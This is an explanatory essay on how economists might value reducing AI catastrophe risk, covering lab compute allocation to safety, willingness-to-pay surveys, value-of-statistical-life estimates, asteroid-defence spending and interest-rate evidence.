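The harm from delaying AI also varies greatly with age. In a rich country, a ten-year-old has roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and an 80-year-old has about a 1-in-20 chance. Over a five-year delay, the child has about a 1-in-2,000 chance of dying, while the 80-year-old's chance is more than one in four. The child also has far more years to lose in a catastrophe. She has good reason to prefer caution, but she can't vote or answer a survey, and a calculation that assumes the same death rate for everyone leaves out her reason for waiting.

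Counting people who are not yet born makes the result less stable. When Jones discounts the future less and AI doesn't affect mortality, the acceptable risk falls toward zero. When AI halves the death rate, however, it rises above 90%, because longer lives keep adding to the population in every later generation. In his example with a fixed number of births, the acceptable risk is 50% if AI doubles the length of life and the planner doesn't discount at all.

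### Can faster progress be safer?

So far, slower progress has meant less risk, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2026) shows that this need not be true if standing still is dangerous too. As Gan explains, the paper separates the risk of remaining at a given level of technology from the risk of moving to the next. Suppose people can already engineer a pandemic but can't yet stop one, and each year in this condition carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. These annual risks add up to about 4% if developing a defence takes 20 years, but about 2% if it takes 10. The risk of the move itself may be the same at either speed.

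In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology advances along a single line, so a society can choose only how fast to go, but a laboratory can also choose what to work on. It could speed up defences and slow down weapons, which would weaken the case for speed in general.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) gives a reason to adopt a new technology slowly at first. As Gan reports it, gradual adoption is best when society learns about the technology's dangers over time. Jones describes an earlier version of the paper, in which the harm is partly irreversible and delaying adoption can therefore be worthwhile. A country that adopts a technology too slowly can catch up later, but it can't always undo a disaster. The paper disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner less than it appears to, because they add the danger of being stuck with the old technology to the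 danger of the new one that Acemoglu and Lensman study.

### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Gan's compute-allocation paper, whose estimates of risk reduction appeared earlier, applies this choice to a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over 18 months, its models improve from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the best human experts. A regulator wants more safety research and can take the computing power from either capability research or serving customers.

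If the computing power for safety comes from customers' share, they get less service during the 18 months, but every new model arrives on schedule. Taking it from capability research instead keeps customers' share intact but delays better models. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous step, though it leaves people exposed to the risks of each level of capability for longer. It also postpones the day when the laboratory no longer needs computing power for capability research and can give it to customers.

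The loss from that postponement depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use. Gan compares the two sources when research has 50% of computing power, safety 14.8% and customers 35.2%. A small shift out of capability research lowers total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 25% more than the same shift out of customer service, but customers may also lose more from it.

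| Share of computing power customers can use afterwards | Hazard removed per unit of service lost, if customers pay | If capability research pays | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The answer switches at a threshold of 63.5%. The threshold rises if the regulator is willing to sacrifice more services, because customers who have already given up a lot of computing power feel each further loss more. It also depends heavily on how much customers value additional service, which Gan assumes rather than measures.

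Part of the fall in risk from 75% to 51% comes from timing. If a laboratory gives safety a constant 14.8% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 58%. To reach 51% with the same loss to customers, it has to give safety more than a third of its computing power at the start and gradually cut that share to 5%. Starting high helps because early discoveries protect against everything that comes later, and because early models are less useful to customers.

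Gan chose the 11.5% sacrifice in customer services as a policy setting, not as an estimate of the best amount to give up, which is probably much larger on the paper's own figures. The sacrifice equals about 2.1 months of average AI services. Even if those services were worth as much as everything Americans consume, about $56,000 a person each year, the loss would be about $10,000 a person. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a 24-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth $2.4 million. The VSL is unreliable for risks this large, but a reduction of only 0.1 points would be enough to offset the loss. Tripling the sacrifice would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 34%, so the last unit of computing power is still worth far more in safety than in customer service.

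These scenario figures come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and they rest on judgments that Gan can vary but not test. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk, because people would be exposed for longer and learn too little in the extra time. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. If it continues at full strength, a constant safety share with the same cost to customers leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

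### What laboratories spend now

Estimates of actual safety spending are poor. The forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* puts the world total for 2024 at just over $100 million but gives no source. The best recent evidence covers one company. Gan reports that Anthropic used best-effort labels to estimate that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026.

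The evidence on the other uses of computing power is better. OpenAI put about three quarters of its 2024 spending on computing power into research and development, and about half in 2025. Anthropic's share in 2025 was about 60%. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, but these include free users and the company's own use of its models as well as research. In Gan's model, a laboratory with more than about 64% of its computing power in research should fund extra safety by slowing that research. Anthropic may be above that threshold, but the accounts don't separate research from other uses clearly enough to tell.

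Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. If research took 73% of that and safety took 6% of the research, safety computing cost about $240 million in three months. The true figure could be much lower, and this estimate excludes salaries. Still, it is more than twice the forum post's worldwide estimate for 2024, so the post's estimate is either out of date or measures something narrower. Epoch AI, which tracks computing power, estimates that the leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing supply, so their accounts don't give a global total for capability spending.

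*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2024), calls for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Gan's model, safety begins with 9% of the computing power that doesn't serve customers and rises to 23% under the constant plan. Under the better-timed plan, it starts at 40% or more and falls back to 9%. A fixed third could therefore be too little at the start and too much later, but regulators could adopt it before anyone knows how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project also proposes minimum shares, one for safety research that outsiders can inspect and one for customers. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no share.

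A minimum share would also be hard to enforce. Safety research can make models more capable, so a laboratory could relabel some of its ordinary work as safety research. Gan finds that laboratories don't yet keep the accounts an auditor would need.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. The pledge did not cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total doubled every year, the pledged amount would be about 1% of it by 2027. Tan notes that in 2024 researchers resigned from the team doing this work, saying that release schedules were taking priority over safety. OpenAI disbanded the team that May, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%.

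## What do people say they would pay or give up?

Jones used the value of a statistical life (VSL), rather than asking people, to get his figure of $100,000 for avoiding a 1% risk of death. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates the share of consumption that a typical person would give up in every period to be sure of a prosperous future instead of facing extinction from AI. In its main case, the share is large even if extinction is 100 years away. Both figures come from models, and real people might not agree with them. Economists have two main ways of asking people what they would pay.

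### Turning answers into prices

In contingent valuation, a researcher describes a programme and asks whether the respondent would pay a particular amount for it. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues told American households about a plan for escort ships that would prevent a second such spill over the next ten years. Each household said whether it would vote for the plan if it meant paying a one-time tax of a given amount, between $10 and $120. Support fell as the tax rose, and the researchers estimated that half of households would have voted yes at about $31. They multiplied this by the number of households to get a total of $2.8 billion.

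A discrete choice experiment asks people to choose between packages that differ in several ways, one of which is the price. An invented choice card for AI might look like this:

| | Programme A | Programme B | No programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills everyone in the next 20 years | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Delay before new AI products arrive | None | 2 years | None |
| Extra tax you pay each year for 20 years | $100 | $400 | $0 |

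Each respondent picks a column, then does the same with several more cards on which the numbers are different. As *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains, the method assumes that every option has some value to people that researchers can't observe, and that people pick the option with the most. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds or subtracts. Suppose they find that the value V of an option is

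V = 0.3 × (tenths of a point of risk removed) − 0.25 × (years of delay) − 0.2 × (hundreds of dollars of tax)

Programme A then has a value of 0.4, programme B has a value of 0.2, and choosing neither has a value of 0. In the usual statistical model, the share of people who choose an option with value V is e^V divided by the sum of e^V for all the options. The model therefore predicts that 40% choose A, 33% choose B and 27% choose neither.

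Dividing the other effects by the effect of the tax converts them into dollars. Removing a tenth of a percentage point of risk is worth 0.3 ÷ 0.2 × $100, or $150 a year, and avoiding a year of delay is worth $125 a year. For comparison, a VSL of $10 million makes a tenth of a percentage point worth $10,000, or $500 a year over 20 years. People who answered like this would value their safety at less than a third of the official figure.

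Researchers already use these methods to price AI products. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked respondents to make six choices between AI subscriptions that differed in monthly price and in how the company treated users' conversations. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that the median amount people would pay each month ranged from $2 for an AI service that offers emotional support to $8.99 for one that helps at work. Unlike protection from extinction, however, a subscription is a private purchase.

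### Why stated values can mislead

In the best-known evidence against contingent valuation, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating waterfowl were dying. They told one group that the covers would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People would pay only 10% more to save a hundred times as many birds, which economists call scope insensitivity. Defenders of the method reply that the questionnaire also described the three numbers as ranging from well under 1% to about 2% of the bird population, so respondents may have seen little difference between them. Exxon, which had an interest in discrediting such surveys, paid for the research.

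Scope insensitivity would make a survey on AI safety nearly useless. Suppose people would pay $100 once for a programme that lowers their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, and also $100 for one that lowers it by 1 percentage point. The first answer implies a VSL of $100,000 and the second a VSL of $10,000, so the researcher could get either figure by choosing which programme to describe. There is reason to expect something like this, because James Hammitt and John Graham (1999) reviewed surveys about health risks and found that willingness to pay usually rose much less than in proportion to the risk reduction.

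People may also promise more than they would pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) compared hypothetical with actual payments in 28 studies and found a median ratio of 1.35, although in some studies people promised several times what they paid. Researchers can remove this bias by selling the good, when that is possible. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants bid for a weekly subscription to an AI model and got it at cost if they bid at least that much. Someone who valued a $4 subscription at $6 would therefore miss a bargain by bidding $3. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) used real incentives with 610 people and found that, on average, they would pay more than the theoretical optimum for a label revealing whether an AI system handles data safely.

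Experiments cannot offer participants a safer world, but they can let them pay to reduce a risk to their own earnings. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of losing all the bonus money they had built up, and could spend resources to lower that risk. As the title indicates, they allocated those resources poorly. Losing a bonus is very different from dying, but if people handle such risks badly even with practice and real money, their answers about a single unfamiliar risk deserve some suspicion.

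A third problem is that some respondents answer "nothing" because they object to the question. They may value safety highly but think that AI companies should pay for it. Analysts call this a protest answer, and usually identify it with a follow-up question and exclude it. If 300 of 1,000 people protest and the other 700 would pay $200 on average, the mean is $200 without the protesters and $140 if they count as zeros. Excluding them also discards a real opinion. Someone who says that a laboratory has no right to endanger her is rejecting willingness to pay in favour of willingness to accept.

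The Exxon Valdez case led the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to ask a panel of experts, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether such surveys could be trusted in setting damages. The panel concluded in 1993 that a good survey could provide a starting point for a court, and it proposed strict safeguards:

- Interview a random sample, preferably face to face.
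- Ask for a yes-or-no vote on a programme with a stated cost, and let people decline to vote.
- Ask what people would pay, because asking what they would accept tends to give much higher figures.
- Remind people of the other things they could buy with the money, and of any substitutes for what they are paying to protect.
- Check that they understood and believed the description, and ask why they voted as they did.
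- Treat the survey as unreliable if the answers barely respond to the size of the benefit.

### How people rank extinction

Surveys about human extinction have mostly asked about people's priorities rather than what they would pay to prevent it. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, four in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 people in total. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent at 15%. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the highest priority of governments and society. The median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

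Someone who puts healthcare first can still be willing to pay a great deal to prevent extinction. The same Americans thought, at the median, that 11% of global income should go to reducing extinction risks and that 2% does now. Eleven percent is more than $10 trillion a year, and a larger share than the 8.1% of GDP that was optimal for AI risk alone in Jones's simulations. But the respondents were dividing the world's income and wouldn't have to pay anything themselves, so their answers don't measure willingness to pay either.

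Their priorities also depend on the form of the question. When the researchers asked about extinction by itself, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group of Americans, who had to rank eight issues, put it sixth on average, ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order all ranked higher. Yet when *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked Americans to compare funding for extinction prevention with funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care, the average answer favoured extinction prevention.

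Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Considering the city first lowered the median probability at which preventing extinction became the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, presumably because it made people notice how much larger the world is. But it had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction and five other issues.

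In the other experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do. The training also didn't change their priorities, though it lowered their median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. That fits the result of each experiment, but not the fact that untrained participants, answering on the same scale, leaned slightly toward extinction prevention in the first experiment and slightly away from it in the second, two months later.

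People's estimates of the risk are unstable too. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a review of such polls, describes two surveys, each of more than 200 people, in which Greenberg asked an identically worded question about extinction. The median answers were 1% and 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. A valuation survey can avoid this problem by telling people what the risk is, but some of them won't believe it.

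How much people would pay also depends on what they think they are preventing. Schubert and colleagues studied how people judge human extinction, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% or from 80% to 100%. Choosing the second step means seeing extinction as uniquely bad, since that step kills fewer additional people but leaves no one to recover. Other participants in the British study answered altered versions of the question.

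| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad (UK) |
|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and happy future | 77% |

The results were similar in the United States, where 19% found extinction uniquely bad under the standard wording and 67% did so when the question described a very good future. Among 28 people who had made reducing existential risk their main cause, the share was 86% even under the standard wording. Most people seem to think first of the deaths. An ordinary survey would therefore mostly measure what they would pay to protect people alive at the time, and adding two or three sentences about the long-term future could change that.

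### Lives now and lives later

Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households, asking them to choose between two programmes with the same cost, one that would save lives now and one that would save more lives later. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of about 7.4% and 3.9% a year. Respondents also valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving seven 60-year-olds.

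Taken literally, the answers mean that someone who will be alive in a century counts for about 2% as much as someone alive today. But people may have had other reasons to choose the earlier programme. Some explained that society would probably find another way to save the future victims. This optimism about technology is no reason to care less about future people, and it doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to find another way.

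Shane Frederick (2003) worded the comparison in several ways and got very different discount rates, some of them close to zero. When he asked whether one death from pollution next year was worse than one death from pollution in 100 years, most people called them equally bad. Their answers to the two kinds of question are compatible if they think that all lives matter equally but that a government with limited money should first help those it is surest of saving. In that case, an analyst who used 45 to 1 to measure how much people value future lives would be mistaking doubts about the programme for indifference to its beneficiaries.

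### Safety against innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to weigh AI safety against innovation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, which works like the choice card above. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. A proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them estimate the effect of each one separately.

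People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The other two features each made a difference of about 3 points. The 12-point figure understates the preference for safety because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to be statistically significant in the main analysis. People who saw AI as risky favoured safety more, and people with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured it less.

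A clear majority chose safety, but many may not have felt strongly about it. Respondents picked the first proposal listed 55.8% of the time, so many probably chose quickly. Being listed first helped a proposal about as much as focusing on safety did. The proposals were listed in random order, so this effect does not bias the results, and the preference for safety was slightly stronger among the 61% who passed a demanding attention check.

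We can't estimate willingness to pay from the experiment because no proposal had a price. If Lundgren and Tallberg had added a tax, and each extra $100 a year had made people 4 points less likely to choose a proposal, the 12-point preference for safety would have been worth $300 a year. Even then, the $300 would have been what people would pay for a proposal that aims at safety, rather than for a specific reduction in risk, because respondents weren't told how much safer a proposal would make them. In *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022), Ehret ran an earlier conjoint experiment in several countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom, to find out how much economic consequences affect the restrictions people want on AI.

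Opinion polls provide even less information about price. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) found that American likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But a person who would pay $5 a year for an off switch and one who would pay $5,000 are counted equally in that 86%. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. Losing the lead would be a real sacrifice, but voters can't compare it with household expenses such as rent.

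Support also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules, but 38% preferred a ban to allowing them with safeguards. A large majority for safety could shrink in the same way if the alternative were lower taxes.

### A survey that could price AI safety

Searches in October 2026 found no survey that asks people what they would pay for a lower risk of AI catastrophe, though one may exist. Such a survey could use the basic design of the choice card above, and would mainly need to add safeguards against the problems economists already know about.

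The survey should state the starting risk instead of asking people to guess it. Experts disagree about the true figure, so the survey should show different respondents different figures, perhaps 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and ask afterwards whether they believed the one they saw. It should vary the size of the risk reduction just as widely. If people would pay about the same for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point as for a full point, the researchers should report that the survey failed and not publish an average.

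The taxes should range from a few dollars to several thousand. At the official VSL, removing a full percentage point of risk is worth $5,000 a year, so a survey with a top tax of $200 couldn't detect a value that large. Many people couldn't afford $5,000, however much they valued their lives, so the researchers should report the results by income. The tax should apply to everyone, so that people don't refuse in the hope that others will pay. A second version could make AI companies pay and pass the cost on in higher prices, to see how many protesters would accept that arrangement.

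The card should still include delay, because lost AI progress may be most of what people give up for safety. Their answers would show how much progress they would give up for a given fall in risk, even if they distrusted the tax. Half of the respondents should also read Schubert and colleagues' reminder about the long-term future. Comparing the two halves would show how much having that future in mind changes what people would pay or give up.

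All of these answers would come from adults. A mother of two might well vote for a higher tax than she would pay for herself alone, but her vote wouldn't show how much of it was for her children.

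## What does behaviour reveal about the value of preventing catastrophe?

Survey respondents can say they would pay more than they really would. Economists therefore like to study choices with real consequences, and for the risk of death, the choice they have studied most is which job to take. Official figures for the value of a statistical life (VSL), such as Jones's $10 million, rest mainly on these studies. But people face the same risk of human extinction whichever job they take, so for catastrophes researchers have to look at what countries spend and how investors behave.

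### Extra pay for dangerous work

If two jobs are alike except that one is more dangerous, the employer has to pay more to fill the dangerous one. Real jobs differ in many ways at once, so researchers collect data on thousands of workers and use regression, a statistical method that estimates how pay changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. A typical equation is

ln(pay) = a + b·(risk of death) + c·(education, age, industry and so on) + error

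Because the equation uses the logarithm of pay, b is roughly the proportional rise in pay for each extra unit of risk. Suppose the researchers measure risk in deaths per 10,000 workers a year and find that b is 0.02. A job with one more death per 10,000 workers a year then pays 2% more, which is $1,000 a year for someone who earns $50,000. Together, 10,000 such workers receive an extra $10 million a year for accepting one more expected death, so the VSL is $10 million.

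The estimate can go wrong if the data leave out something that affects both pay and danger. People with more ability can earn more, and they tend to give up some of that pay for safer work. If the researchers can't measure ability, dangerous jobs look badly paid and b comes out too low, sometimes below zero. Dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty or far from home, and if part of the extra pay is for that, b comes out too high.

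Another problem is that the people who mind risk least take the risky jobs. In a town where half the workers would accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk for $500 a year and the other half would want $3,000, employers need to offer only about $500 if the first half can fill all the dangerous jobs. A researcher would then find a VSL of $5 million, even though half the workers have a VSL of $30 million. Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen published one of the first wage studies in 1976, using insurance records on unusually dangerous occupations. They estimated a VSL of about $200,000 in 1967 money, or roughly $2 million today, and warned that workers in such jobs probably care less about risk than most people do.

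The method also assumes that workers know the risk. If a job kills 1 in 10,000 workers a year but they believe it kills 1 in 20,000, accepting it for an extra $1,000 a year implies that they value their lives at $20 million. A researcher who uses the true risk would calculate only $10 million. If workers overestimate the danger, the researcher's estimate will be too high.

### What Americans gave up during Covid-19

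Jones uses the pandemic as an example of a collective choice. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if experts are right that AI is at least as dangerous.

The value per life implied by the pandemic precautions depends on how many more people would have died without them. The 0.3% death rate counts only those who died despite the precautions. At today's income of about $85,000 a person, 4% is $3,400. If the precautions saved another 0.3% of the population, that implies a value of about $1.1 million per life, far below the official VSL, but if they saved only 0.03%, it implies $11 million. The pandemic therefore can't show whether the public agrees with the official figure.

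Jones doesn't want to rely on the comparison. He points out that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that people should have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%. Like his $100,000 figure for AI, this is the amount worth paying to remove the whole risk.

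Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home protected themselves more than they protected others, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Much of the 4% may therefore have been private self-protection, whereas staying at home would protect nobody from extinction. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, whose 2021 study Jones cites for the economic loss, found that legal orders explained only 7 points of a 60-point fall in visits to businesses, so people mostly stayed away by choice.

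GDP also leaves out much of what people gave up. Children, who were at little risk from the disease, lost months of school because of decisions made by adults, and that loss hardly affects that year's output.

### Defending the planet from asteroids

Chevalier prefers to compare AI with asteroids. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that deflects one protects all the others too. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025. In 2022 its DART spacecraft hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier works out what value of life would justify this spending:

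1. An asteroid that might end civilisation arrives about once in 700,000 years. One that could destroy a city arrives about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States. Together these give a risk of about 2.4 in a million a year.
2. She guesses that the programme has halved the risk. Over ten years, that is a cut of 12 in a million, or 0.0012 percentage points.
3. For 340 million Americans, this saves about 4,080 expected lives.
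4. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion. Dividing by 4,080 gives about $735,000 per life, which she rounds to $0.75 million.

Jones's benchmark for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million, ten times as much. The gap depends heavily on the first step of Chevalier's calculation, which adds the two risks together and multiplies by the whole population. An asteroid that can destroy one city therefore counts as killing all 340 million Americans. Even the larger asteroid might not kill that many. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) reproduces a table from a 2010 National Research Council report, in which the object that arrives once in 700,000 years is 1 km wide and causes a "possible global catastrophe". A mass extinction requires an object 10 km wide, which arrives about once in 100 million years.

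| Assumption about deaths | Expected American lives saved | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's: every impact she counts kills all Americans | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| A city-killer that hits the US kills 1 million, and a 1 km asteroid kills everyone | 2,434 | $1.2 million |
| The same, but a 1 km asteroid kills a quarter of Americans | 612 | $4.9 million |
| The same, but a 1 km asteroid kills a tenth of Americans | 248 | $12 million |
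| Count only 10 km asteroids, which kill everyone | 17 | $176 million |

If a 1 km asteroid would kill fewer than about one in six Americans, the United States has been spending at least as much on planetary defence as Jones's benchmark implies. If the only purpose is to prevent extinction, it has been spending far more than that. But AI Impacts argues that people mostly pay for planetary defence because of smaller, more frequent impacts, so it would be wrong to count the whole budget as spending to prevent extinction.

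The guess that the programme halved the risk may be too generous. Astronomers already know where almost all the largest asteroids are. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, writes that detection has greatly improved our estimate of the risk. But detection saves lives only when someone finds an asteroid that would have hit and can do something about it. If the programme removed a tenth of the risk instead of half, every implied value in the table would be five times higher.

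The other inputs matter less. A cost of $2.3 billion, closer to the actual spending, would lower Chevalier's figure to about $0.56 million. Counting more than ten years changes little if the programme must keep spending its present $300 million a year to work, because costs and lives saved then grow together. Counting foreigners would greatly lower the implied value, since the same spending protects about 8 billion people.

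Another problem is that the division gives the average cost of saving a life, and people often pay much less for something than it is worth to them. A parent who buys a $20 smoke alarm may value her family's safety at far more than $20. Finding an upper limit on what a country will pay requires a project that it understood and turned down. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that each extra dollar removes as much risk as the last, so a country that wanted more safety could have bought it at the same price.

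*Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a study by Asa Palley and colleagues forthcoming in *Management Science*, looks at projects one at a time. According to a summary from the Darden School of Business, where Palley teaches, the researchers built a decision tree with more than 200 branches, covering an asteroid's size, where it might land and whether anyone could stop it. They found that asteroids of 140 metres or less pose a greater total threat than those of 500 metres or more, because about 150,000 of the smaller ones are nearby and astronomers have found almost none of them.

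The model's results depended most on the value assigned to a human life. The Vera Rubin telescope in Chile, which costs $700 million, is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $1.18 million. Adding the NEO Surveyor space telescope, which costs another $800 million, is worthwhile if a life is worth more than $3 million. The second threshold is higher because the first telescope would already have found many of the asteroids.

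Rubin, which opened in 2025, is only weak evidence that its funders value a life at $1.18 million or more, because the telescope also does a lot of other astronomy and they might have built it anyway. NEO Surveyor is a better test because its main purpose is finding dangerous asteroids. If governments launch it knowing these odds, they will have acted as if a life were worth at least $3 million, four times Chevalier's figure.

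The Darden summary says that economists estimate the VSL from projects that governments have funded, and that the results range from $45,000 to $18.3 million. Using such a figure to judge whether governments spend enough would be circular. Wage studies may have other faults, but they don't have this problem.

### Can interest rates reveal fear of AI?

Investors bet trillions of dollars on the future, so their behaviour might show whether they expect AI to transform it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either extreme growth or extinction should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). People have little reason to save now if they expect to be rich or dead in 20 years, and when fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

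The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is growth in consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. ρ is impatience, which includes the yearly chance of human extinction. With σ at 1, ρ at 1% and growth at 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. No rich country has long-term rates anywhere near that. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is decades away or markets are badly wrong about it.

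The argument assumes that investors foresee what is coming and that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI keeps inventing new things worth buying, people may value an extra dollar in the future as much as they do now, in which case growth wouldn't raise interest rates. They also accept that risky growth could lower rates, because people save more when they are unsure of their income.

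Later models suggest that these exceptions could be important. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from companies' spending on AI that investors expect long-term growth of about 7% a year, with a lot of risk. By the Ramsey rule above, the interest rate should be about 8%, but in their model it rises by only half a percentage point. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. By contrast, Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) assumed that households with more wealth would control more of the automated labour, and found that interest rates would rise substantially before the technology arrived.

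The behaviour of bond investors is just as hard to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was largest when forecasters took a release as a sign of faster progress, which is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts. In the paper's simplest model, the average release either made investors expect slightly slower growth or lowered the yearly chance they assigned to an extreme outcome, either disaster or limitless wealth, by about 0.1 percentage points. The second reading is hard to believe for all 30 releases, because investors would have had to start by putting that chance at about 3% a year, unless other news kept pushing it back up.

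Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They also report that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. It isn't obvious which theory predicts this difference.

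Even if the theory were right, interest rates would be a poor gauge of the risks that matter here. A 10% chance of extinction over the next 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to ρ. Jones's baseline of 1% over ten years adds 0.1 points, which nobody could detect in interest rates that move ten times as much for unknown reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, which has risen by about a full point in the United States since 2020. Their estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total around AI news, and news about government deficits explained only about a fifth of the rise. They call the rest a puzzle.

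Even a clear signal from the bond market would show only what investors believe about the risk of extinction, not how much they value preventing it. Suppose two people expect a 10% chance of extinction, and one would give up half her income to prevent it while the other would give up nothing. Neither can reduce the risk by buying bonds, so they might hold the same ones.

### What does low spending prove?

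Suppose Chevalier is right that countries spend too little on asteroid defence, judged by the VSL. AI laboratories also devote only a small share of their computing power to safety. One explanation is that people value preventing extinction less than the combined value of the lives at stake. Chevalier considers this possible, but she cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans called asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't work on it. The survey question included no price, but the answers suggest that Americans care about preventing an asteroid strike.

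People may care about preventing catastrophe and still misjudge small probabilities. A voter can't easily tell a risk of 1 in 700,000 from one of 1 in 7,000, so she can't easily tell whether a budget is a hundred times too small. Chevalier thinks this is an even greater problem for AI, where experts also disagree.

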